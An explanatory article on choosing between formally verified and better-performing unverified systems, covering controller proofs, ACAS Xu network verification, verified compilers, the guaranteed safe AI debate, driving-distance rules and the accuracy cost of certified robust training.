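# Choosing between verified systems and better-performing unverified ones

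## What it means for a system to be verified, certified or tested

Some machines and programs come with a proof that they behave as their designers specified. Others do the same job better, or do more of it, but the only evidence for them is a good record. A manufacturer, an airline or a hospital that could use either has to decide how much performance to give up for the proof. The problem has grown since engineers began training controllers and diagnostic tools on data instead of writing them by hand, because trained systems often score well but are hard to verify.

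In a textbook control task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it from falling. The controller earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, up to 500. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, took six controllers that had each averaged at least 490 points and tried to prove that they would keep the pole up for 200 steps from every permitted starting position. They could not prove this for any of the six, and for one the proof covered only the first 27 steps. Two of the controllers did fail in simulation. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of a thousand runs would almost certainly have missed the failure.

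They then retrained a larger set of controllers on the situations where the proof had failed. Over 48 runs, the number of steps they could prove rose from about 64 on average to at least 93, while the average score fell from 496 to 423. The median controller still scored 492, so at least half lost very little and some lost a lot. None reached a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. Choosing a pole controller therefore means choosing between a higher average score and a longer guarantee. There was no such trade-off on another task, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. There, 53 of 60 runs ended in a complete proof, and the average score rose from 84 to 92.

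### Verified, certified, validated

A *specification* is a precise statement of how a system must behave. In the pole's specification, from every starting state, the pole must stay within its permitted angle and the cart must stay on its track at every step up to the 200th. In the car's, from every starting state, the car must reach the hilltop by the 200th step. A system is *verified* when someone has shown, by mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, that it meets a written specification under stated assumptions.

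König and colleagues check whether a controller is safe by tracking every state the system could reach. They divide the region of starting states wherever the controller's decision changes. They then use the equations of motion to move each piece forward one step, check whether any piece has left the safe region, and repeat. When they cannot compute a piece exactly, they make it slightly too large so that it still includes every reachable state. The method can therefore prove that a system is safe, but it may also report a safe system as unsafe.

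*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper arguing for AI systems with quantitative guarantees. It lists three parts that any such guarantee needs: a specification, a verifier that supplies the proof or bound, and a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. In the cart-and-pole example, the world model is the equations of motion. If those equations are wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real cart.

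A system is *certified* when an authority has accepted that it meets the authority's rules, whether or not anyone has proved anything about it. Type approval of vehicles and clearance of medical devices are both forms of certification. A system is *validated* when someone has measured it in trials or in use and found that it does what its users need. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes verification from validation with two old engineering questions: "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation.

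A system can be verified, certified or tested without being the other two. The valley-climbing controllers are only verified, because they drive simulated cars, which no authority certifies and nobody needs to test on a road.

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying computer security, grades evaluations from EAL 1 to EAL 7. According to seL4, the project behind a mathematically proved operating-system kernel (the core of the system, which controls memory and hardware), the standard requires formal modelling only from EAL 6 upward. A product can therefore be certified at EAL 4 without a mathematical proof or evidence that customers who installed it suffered fewer break-ins.

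*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car controller that had been validated, as far as a simulation can validate anything, but not verified. The controller went through 1,000 test runs without a failure, but the analysis could not prove it safe and flagged a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of its input, several of which the test runs had almost never visited. The tests may have missed a rare danger in those regions, or the cautious analysis may have raised a false alarm. Because false alarms are possible, a missing proof is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

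The proved kernel also shows how much verification and certification can differ for a single product. Even at EAL 7, Common Criteria requires only an informal argument that the program code matches the design, whereas the kernel's proof extends to the binary code that the processor executes. The proof does not cover the standard's other requirements, such as testing and life-cycle support, so a company that builds a product on the kernel must still meet those.

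Writers in the field do not use these words consistently, and the differences can mislead.

- NASA means by verification showing that an end product conforms to its requirements, which engineers can do by inspection or testing.
- Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a talk to systems engineers, apply both words twice, once to the requirements and once to the finished product.
- Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a carmaker can meet the recommendation for "formal verification" by testing, provided the specification is in formal notation.
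- Kresse and colleagues write "certified safe" for what is here a proof, with no authority involved.
- Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, call their controllers "formally verified" when the guarantee is statistical.

June Andronick, who works on the seL4 proofs, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that people use "verified" for anything from "this program never divides by zero" to "every possible behaviour matches the specification". The narrow sense, in which every possible behaviour matches the specification, is better for comparing systems because the broad sense hides the difference a buyer might be paying for.

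### Who decides, and for what conditions

The *deployer* is the person or organisation that decides to put a system into use, such as a manufacturer, an airline, a hospital or sometimes a patient. The deployer hopes to gain *performance*, which is how well the system does its task on average in real conditions, measured by outcomes such as crashes, missed diagnoses or time saved. The pole's score is only a stand-in for performance in this sense. The *verification cost* is the performance, range of use, money or time that someone gives up to make a system verifiable.

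Every assurance holds for some *operating domain*, the conditions in which a system is approved or designed to work. For a car, these are roads, speeds and weather; for a diagnostic tool, they are mostly the kinds of patients it is used on. In a self-driving design that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, monitors check during the drive whether the car is still inside its domain, and start a backup manoeuvre if it is about to leave. Who is responsible at a given moment depends heavily on the domain. In *Level 2* driving automation, the driver must supervise at all times. In *Level 3*, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, so the system has to work within its domain without a human watching.

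Deployers and regulators seldom judge a proof or a test result by itself. They want a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include a proof, or a vehicle's crash record together with some reason to think that future road conditions will resemble past ones.

### Readable systems and proved systems

Explainability is a different property from verification, and a system can have either without the other. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists a kind of safety that depends on explanation, which requires a system to be able to communicate its expected behaviour, reasoning and limits to the people around it. On that view, a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. Clinicians in particular have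 to understand a recommendation before they can trust it.

One of the six pole controllers was a decision tree three questions deep, with at most eight outcomes, which anybody could read in a minute. It scored close to the maximum, but König and colleagues still found starting positions from which it failed before step 200. A reader can see from the tree what the controller will do at any given step, but not whether it will fail over a run of 200 steps.

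In the reverse case, researchers have proved something about a neural network that nobody can read. The workshop report's example is ACAS Xu, a family of networks for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It is a standard benchmark for tools that prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that a guarantee can hold for a system that remains uninterpretable. They don't require the proof to be readable either, because a computer can check a formal proof with a few hundred lines of code, and people need to understand only those lines.

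Readability and verifiability help each other in practice. König and colleagues chose decision trees because their simple yes-or-no splits make the reachable states easier to compute, and the same splits make the trees readable. This is convenient for the verifier, but a deployer who accepts a readable model in place of a proved one does not get a proof of how it behaves.

### Kinds of assurance

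Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of checking a system on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and level 1 is ad hoc testing. Levels 4 and 5 use automated tools to search for inputs on which the system fails. At level 9 the verifier supplies a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero, and level 10 also requires that humans can read the proof. They count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. The scale leaves out regulatory approval and clinical trials, which are the evidence many deployers have. The table sorts the main kinds of check by the claim each one supports.

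| Kind of assurance | What it claims | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The system meets its specification in every case that the world model covers | The model is accurate, and the specification captures what matters |
| Statistical bound | With confidence at least 1 − δ, the chance that a scenario violates the specification is at most ε | Scenarios in use come from the same distribution as the sampled ones |
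| Controlled trial | Users or patients did better with the system than a comparison group did without it | Later users resemble those in the trial, and the system stays the same |
| Process certification | The maker did the work that a standard lists, and an authority accepted the evidence | Work of that kind produces safe systems |
| Record in use | Failures were this rare over this much use | Conditions stay as they were, and people notice and report failures |

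Curcio and colleagues make the table's statistical claim about their controllers. The developer picks ε and δ, and the guarantee allows rare failures that a proof would exclude.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, is the clearest example of process certification. According to seL4, it sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft and none for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The 71 objectives require, among other things, that every detailed requirement be accurate, verifiable and consistent with the level above it. The objectives concern the evidence a developer must produce, most of which does not require a mathematical proof.

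Trials are a weaker test of systems that learn, because the version tested may no longer exist. According to the workshop report, regulators' statistical methods were developed for structured data with few variables, and researchers still lack good tools for evaluating a model that its makers retrain as new patient data arrive.

A system's track record can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same operating domain is probably below one per million miles. But human drivers may get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, and the record would then no longer reflect current driving conditions.

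### What deployers choose, and what they should choose

When one system performs better but lacks the assurance another has, which do deployers choose, and which should they choose?

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as finding the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of staying safe is at least some fixed level. Reward stands for things like arriving quickly, and the safety condition for avoiding fatal accidents, so a faster arrival can't justify falling below the required safety level. This engineering formulation doesn't settle the choice between verified and better-performing unverified systems, because performance is often itself a matter of safety. If the unverified car has fewer crashes, the deployer is weighing the lives it could save against the verified car's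 safety guarantee, and can no longer separate reward from the safety constraint. Participants in the 2025 workshop raised a related worry, that designing against exaggerated worst cases could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

It is hard to study what deployers choose, partly because few choices are purely between a verified system and an unverified one. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that produced the seL4 proofs, wrote some years ago that cost had confined formal methods to applications where they were absolutely necessary. Verified components usually sit among unverified ones. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped the proved kernel in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, but a proved kernel does not make the rest of a car's software proved. Some designs deliberately mix the two. In *runtime assurance*, a simple verified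 component monitors a complex unverified one and takes over when a safety limit is near, so a company that buys such a system has chosen both. In other choices, neither option has a proof. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports that in the heating and cooling of buildings, fixed rules rely on conservative margins that keep equipment running unnecessarily, while learned controllers offer no hard guarantee at every decision.

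The options also differ in ways other than assurance. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers of its own, and Heiser says that few people have the expertise to design a good system on top of it. Most successful projects either worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of Heiser's university. When a firm picks Linux instead, an observer cannot easily tell whether it placed little value on the proof or simply needed the drivers. The options can also differ in their range of use. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) reports safe operating regions backed by a statistical bound that were about 6 times larger than the mathematically certified region for the cart and pole, and about 224 times larger for a simulated quadrotor drone. A deployer who turned down the mathematical certificate for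 the drone might only have wanted the larger operating region.

Datasets of systems in use leave out systems that were never built. The workshop report gives aircraft autopilots that steer by camera as a case where regulators need new ways to certify, because engineers struggle to verify the vision component formally. A manufacturer that shelves such an autopilot because it sees no route to approval is choosing between assurance and performance as much as any buyer does, but its decision leaves no sales figures or accident record. Any count of what deployers chose therefore misses an unknown number of cases in which a system was unavailable because of the rules or a guess about them.

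## What a proof covers and what it leaves open

The benefit of choosing a verified system depends on what its proof covers. The *guaranteed safe AI* approach of Dalrymple and colleagues requires the world model to include every effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Any simplification should err toward including events that cannot happen rather than omitting events that can. If the world model, the specification or the verifier is wrong, the system can fail in use despite the guarantee.

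### Where a guarantee can fail

Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft's controls. For a system that deals with people, markets or ecosystems, they would have to learn much of the model from data, and learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues would include that uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. König and colleagues wanted a 200-step proof for their pole controllers. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of model error per step, even a flawless 200-step proof would support only about 82 percent confidence.

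A world model can also leave something out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical effects in the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, a program that repeatedly reads one row can flip bits in the row beside it. A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps what the program stored. If an attacker makes that assumption false, the proof is still correct, but its guarantee no longer applies to the machine.

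The specification is a separate weak point. Nobody has a precise definition of harm that covers every case, so engineers write down a proxy that tracks harm in ordinary situations. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop matching the real aim once a system optimises for it. For example, a car that never leaves the garage meets a specification that only forbids collisions. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can help. No one can write a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can write down how far the car must stay from every object on the road. This moves part of the difficulty into the world model, which has to describe how a camera turns a street into pixels.

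Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs too. A tool that searches through a neural network's behaviour is much larger than a simple proof checker, and rounding errors in the tool's arithmetic can make it accept a false statement.

### The ACAS Xu networks

When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu gives the unmanned aircraft one of five advisories each second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table. The situations differ in the distance and angles between the two aircraft, their speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

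The collision avoidance table took more than 2 gigabytes even after its designers had thinned it 180-fold, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). A modern computer holds that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on older machines, ideally in under 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network that imitated the table needed only 2.4 megabytes but ran 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

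The networks performed about as well as the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the near-collision rate was 1.45 per 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 with the table, though the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. The networks were also harder to verify, because a computer can check a table entry by entry, while a network also produces an output for every point between the entries. The engineers had turned to networks because of the cost of certifying hardware.

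In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of an early prototype of these 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive (on) and outputs zero otherwise (off). If we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations that a standard algorithm can solve. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, far too many to try. Their tool lets neurons break the on-off rule temporarily, repairs the violations, and splits the problem into cases only when the same neuron keeps needing repair. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough.

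For each property, the tool searches for an input that violates it. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. The researchers tested ten properties.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
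| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 of 45; the tool ran out of time on 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | False for 35 of 36 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Tool ran out of time on the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | False for the one network tested |
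| Four others, on near or distant intruders | Each proved for one network |

The two failures had different causes. The last false property exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network. The other property failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team judged this behavior acceptable and decided that the specification was at fault. The verifier could also be wrong, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee a correct answer.

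The first row of the table covers head-on approaches only under narrow conditions. The intruder must be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Two aircraft at the same height would then be less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn would change the course by less than three degrees in that time, so no advisory could keep them apart. The proof rules out only an absurd advisory at that moment.

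A proof about every single input also does not settle what the aircraft will do when its sensors are noisy. Because position measurements are uncertain, ACAS Xu considers several possible positions of the intruder and picks the advisory with the best weighted total score. If a left turn is best at one position and a right turn at another, "clear of conflict" could have the best total without being best at any single position.

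### From single advisories to whole encounters

To find out whether the aircraft would avoid each other, a verifier has to follow the encounter second by second. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, generously assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They started from every near-collision, meaning less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards to see whether an encounter that began at long range could end there. To make this feasible, they rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before feeding it to the networks.

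The method usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the same encounters ended in near-collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. These networks could satisfy every property in the table that Katz and colleagues had proved and still steer an aircraft into danger.

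Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Even 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners usually cruise. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision when the system used the original networks. Random testing was much worse at finding such cases. When the aircraft were closing vertically as well as horizontally, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 0.07 near-collisions, so most batches would have contained none. The designers had also used 1.5 million encounters in their original evaluation, although they drew them from realistic flight patterns.

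Pilots add another kind of uncertainty because they can respond late or wrongly. A proof that allowed for every possible response would almost always fail, since some sequence of bad manoeuvres leads to a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates the probability of a near-collision, for smaller networks that advise climbing or descending. In its model, the aircraft responds a second late and accelerates the wrong way 20 percent of the time. Under that model, the probability is guaranteed to be below 6.05 percent for any encounter starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The calculation took about ten days.

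That 6 percent bound is for the worst starting position and overstates the risk by design, so it doesn't mean that 6 percent of encounters are expected to end badly. It is hundreds of times higher than the average near-collision rates in Julian and colleagues' simulations of the turn-advising system. The bound and the averages are for different networks and encounters, but they illustrate a common choice between a loose bound that covers every case in a model and a low average that covers only a sample.

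### How large a network current tools can handle

Progress since 2017 has been uneven. Kuper, Katz and colleagues wrote in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that general proof tools of this kind had until recently handled fewer than ten neurons. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, can now handle image networks with millions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

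At that size, the usual property is *local robustness*, which means that the network gives a particular image the same label after any change up to a small fixed amount. A proof of local robustness covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one image and does not establish that the original label was right. The ACAS Xu properties covered larger regions of a much simpler space, with five inputs per network. In 2025, *Science of Safe AI* still described formal verification as having serious problems of scale. It added that these tools often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether a scene contains a pedestrian, because there is usually no formula for them. In November 2026, *Conv-Reluplex* extended the 2017 method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, and it still cited the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique might work on real networks.

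The main obstacle to a proof can be the number of inputs rather than the number of neurons. Bak and Tran's rounding method only has to run the network on a finite list of combinations of input values, so it works for a network of any size or design. But the list grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for a controller that reads a few speeds and distances but not for one that steers by camera.

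### What proofs have bought in ordinary software

Conventional programs have a longer record, and two studies looked for remaining bugs in verified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate C programs into machine code. One was CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. The researchers generated random C programs with a single correct meaning, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for results that disagreed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

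The bugs that made CompCert generate wrong code were in parts that its proof did not cover. In one case, its description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. This was a small example of a world-model error, and a later tool in the chain caught it. After the developers fixed the bugs, researchers used about six years of processor time to test the version then in development and found no more wrong code. No other compiler they tested did as well. CompCert also attempted fewer optimisations than the big compilers, so it had fewer chances to go wrong. Even so, the researchers found bugs in the optimising middle stage of every other compiler and none in CompCert's, which the proof covered.

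In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. By reading code and running tests, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to agree with each other, though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

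Three prototypes are too few to establish a failure rate, and neither study measured how much harm the proofs prevented for users. But both found the remaining bugs at the boundaries between what was proved and what was not, so buyers of verified software can focus their testing there. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

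### Can strong guarantees reach the physical world?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed proving that physical machines are safe. In one of their examples, a machine that manufactures DNA would run only if it had a proof that the product was safe for people. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees of this kind cannot be achieved in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the physical world.

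Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. This did not guarantee that the rover would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

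The gap is far wider for DNA. Dickson reasons that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Modellers would also need detailed measurements of the body they were simulating, which nobody can yet take. The finished proof would cover only the design, so a buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine matches it, with no faulty parts or hidden back doors.

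Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related criticism of guaranteed safe AI in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and would rather spend the effort on listing specific threats and asking why each would or would not happen. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to produce useful results.

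Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the first objection applies to every safety method. Testing also relies on assumptions about the world, and those in a world model are at least written down where others can criticise them. That is an advantage, though it doesn't make the model accurate. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate world model, so a good enough model must be possible. But a model inside an AI may be of no use to a verifier that cannot read it.

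Omohundro's main reply is that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified, instead of verifying whatever already exists. Bridge builders, for example, follow design rules with known limits instead of simulating every atom, and a computer can prove that a plan obeys the rules. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, which it now does. That makes the verifier's work easier, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help there. Dickson's doubts were about the model and the specification, and the bridge example does not resolve them, because a proof that the plan follows the rules does not show that the rules are good. The evidence for that comes from experiments and from bridges that stayed up.

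Defenders can also settle for weaker guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That specification needs only a list of forbidden sequences, although the list would not include new pathogens. They also accept an upper limit on the probability of failure in place of certainty. Dickson replies that a guarantee with a 1 percent failure rate is of little interest for a machine that could make a weapon, because people would be trying to cause a failure and a single one could be catastrophic. For collision avoidance, however, a tight enough bound would be useful, because regulators already compare systems by their rate of near-collisions.

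The two sides are closer on modest uses. Dickson expects verification to keep making cars and drones safer, and Hatfield-Dodds wants it to be one of several approaches. Hatfield-Dodds still objects that software written to be provable will perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Verification-friendly networks are one possible compromise. Kuper and colleagues recommend small networks with simple on-off neurons, but note that developers might have to accept lower accuracy. In the ACAS Xu case, splitting the task among 45 small networks made verification easier with almost no loss of performance, although the engineers had done it only to save computing time.

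## How much performance verification costs

The ACAS Xu engineers gave up almost no performance, while the pole controllers retrained for longer proofs lost about 15 percent of their average score. The performance loss varies this much because it has four different sources, and a deployer can reduce some of them more easily than others.

Worst-case assumptions make a system cautious, because the proof has to cover the worst behaviour the world model allows, however rare. Restricting a system to simple designs rules out components that would perform better but that nobody can analyse. A narrower operating domain leaves a system idle in conditions where it would probably have worked. The simulated drone's proved region was a tiny fraction of the region supported by statistical evidence, and Level 3 cars drive themselves only in a narrow set of conditions. Expense and delay don't make the finished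 system worse, but they can prevent it from being built. The proof for the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years and was 200,000 lines long.

### Worst-case assumptions and the distance between cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for automated cars, written so that a carmaker can prove that its software follows them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They want to prove that the car never causes a crash. It could still be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

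One of the rules is to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop in time if it brakes hard. The smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

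Suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is half a second, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during it. The rear car covers 15.25 metres before braking and reaches 31 m/s. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 56 metres. The rear car needs another 120 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², or 80 metres at 6 m/s². The safe distance is therefore about 79 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 39 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². The last column of the table shows how many cars a lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

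| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 50 m | 1,950 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 135 m | 770 |

Every row uses the same proof, but the assumptions differ, and they change the road's capacity by a factor of three. If the proof assumes no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as already stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. Under looser assumptions, a car following at 39 metres could hit a front car that brakes at 10 m/s², and the proof would not cover that crash.

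Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. Under this rule, whoever picks the braking figures determines most of the performance lost to verification. Engineers can also reduce that loss by making the car respond faster. Cutting its response time from half a second to a tenth would shrink the 79 metres to about 61.

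### Accuracy lost to certified training

Among learned models, the loss of performance from verification has been measured best in image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers try to prove local robustness to changes of limited size in every colour value of a picture, usually up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

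*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two ways of training the same seven-layer network. In *adversarial training*, the developer searches for altered images that fool the network and trains it on those. In *certified training*, the developer also trains the network to lower a calculated upper limit on its worst-case error, so that a verifier can later prove it robust. The first row of the table shows results from ordinary training of the same kind of network, taken from the benchmark library *CTBENCH* (2024).

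| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct after a strong attack | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not given | not given |
| Adversarial, 2 steps | 88.7% | 72.4% | none of 10 images tried |
| Certified, 2 steps | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial, 8 steps | 73.6% | 42.0% | none of 10 images tried |
| Certified, 8 steps | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

At 2 steps, the certified network classifies 12 percentage points fewer images correctly than the ordinary one. Robustness alone accounts for less than 3 of those points, based on the accuracy lost to adversarial training, which provides no proof. Making the robustness provable accounts for the other 9 or so. At 8 steps, robustness lowers accuracy by about 18 points and provability lowers it by another 20, so a guarantee over a wider range of changes reduces accuracy far more.

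The adversarially trained networks also did better under attack. A deployer who went by test results alone would pick them on both counts. The case for the certified network is that a better attack can't break its guarantee. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes a history of defences that looked effective until someone devised a cleverer attack or just tuned an old one better.

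### Why provable networks are less accurate

Verification reduces performance largely because of how the computer calculates the worst case. The most common method in certified training, *interval bound propagation*, replaces each colour value with a range and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change.

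Interval arithmetic is fast but crude, because it ignores how neurons' outputs depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output the same number x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Certified training rewards the network for keeping the ranges narrow, which it can do by becoming less sensitive to its input in general, including to the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

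One sign of this is that simple interval training switches off many neurons. But that can't be the whole explanation, because *CTBENCH* found that newer methods switched off even more neurons and were still more accurate on an easy task, reading handwritten digits with small changes allowed. More precise bounds tend to produce worse networks, apparently because they make the training target change abruptly, which makes it hard to optimise.

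The best recent methods therefore combine the interval calculation with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues had the certified network learn from an adversarially trained one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a different version of that idea. At 2 steps, its network got 81.6 percent of unaltered images right, with 64.6 percent proved robust. De Palma still describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as significant.

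Developers can choose how much weight to put on each part of the mixture, so the accuracy they give up for a certificate varies. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, mapped the whole range of trade-offs for several methods. They often found settings that beat the published ones on both accuracy and provability, so some of the reported loss in accuracy came from poor tuning. They also found that recent progress had been smaller than claimed, especially for larger changes to the input. The loss also depends on how difficult the task is. On handwritten digits with small changes allowed, Melis and colleagues' certified network scored 99.25 percent, against 99.50 for ordinary training, and was proved robust on 98.5 percent of the digits.

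### Restricting the design instead

A developer can avoid interval calculations by building a network with a known limit on its sensitivity. In the networks that Brau and colleagues describe, the scores can change by at most L times the change in the input. If the winning class leads the runner-up by m, no change of size up to m / (L√2) can alter the label. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the label is safe against any change up to about 0.28. The computer gets this guarantee from the single pass that classifies the image.

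In exchange, every layer has to respect the limit. Standard attention layers, which language models depend on, have no such limit. *LipNeXt* (2026) proves that a filter that blends neighbouring pixels within one channel of an image can preserve distances exactly only if it just shifts the image, possibly also flipping the sign of its values. Such filters are a basic part of most image networks, but the *LipNeXt* design replaces them with shifts.

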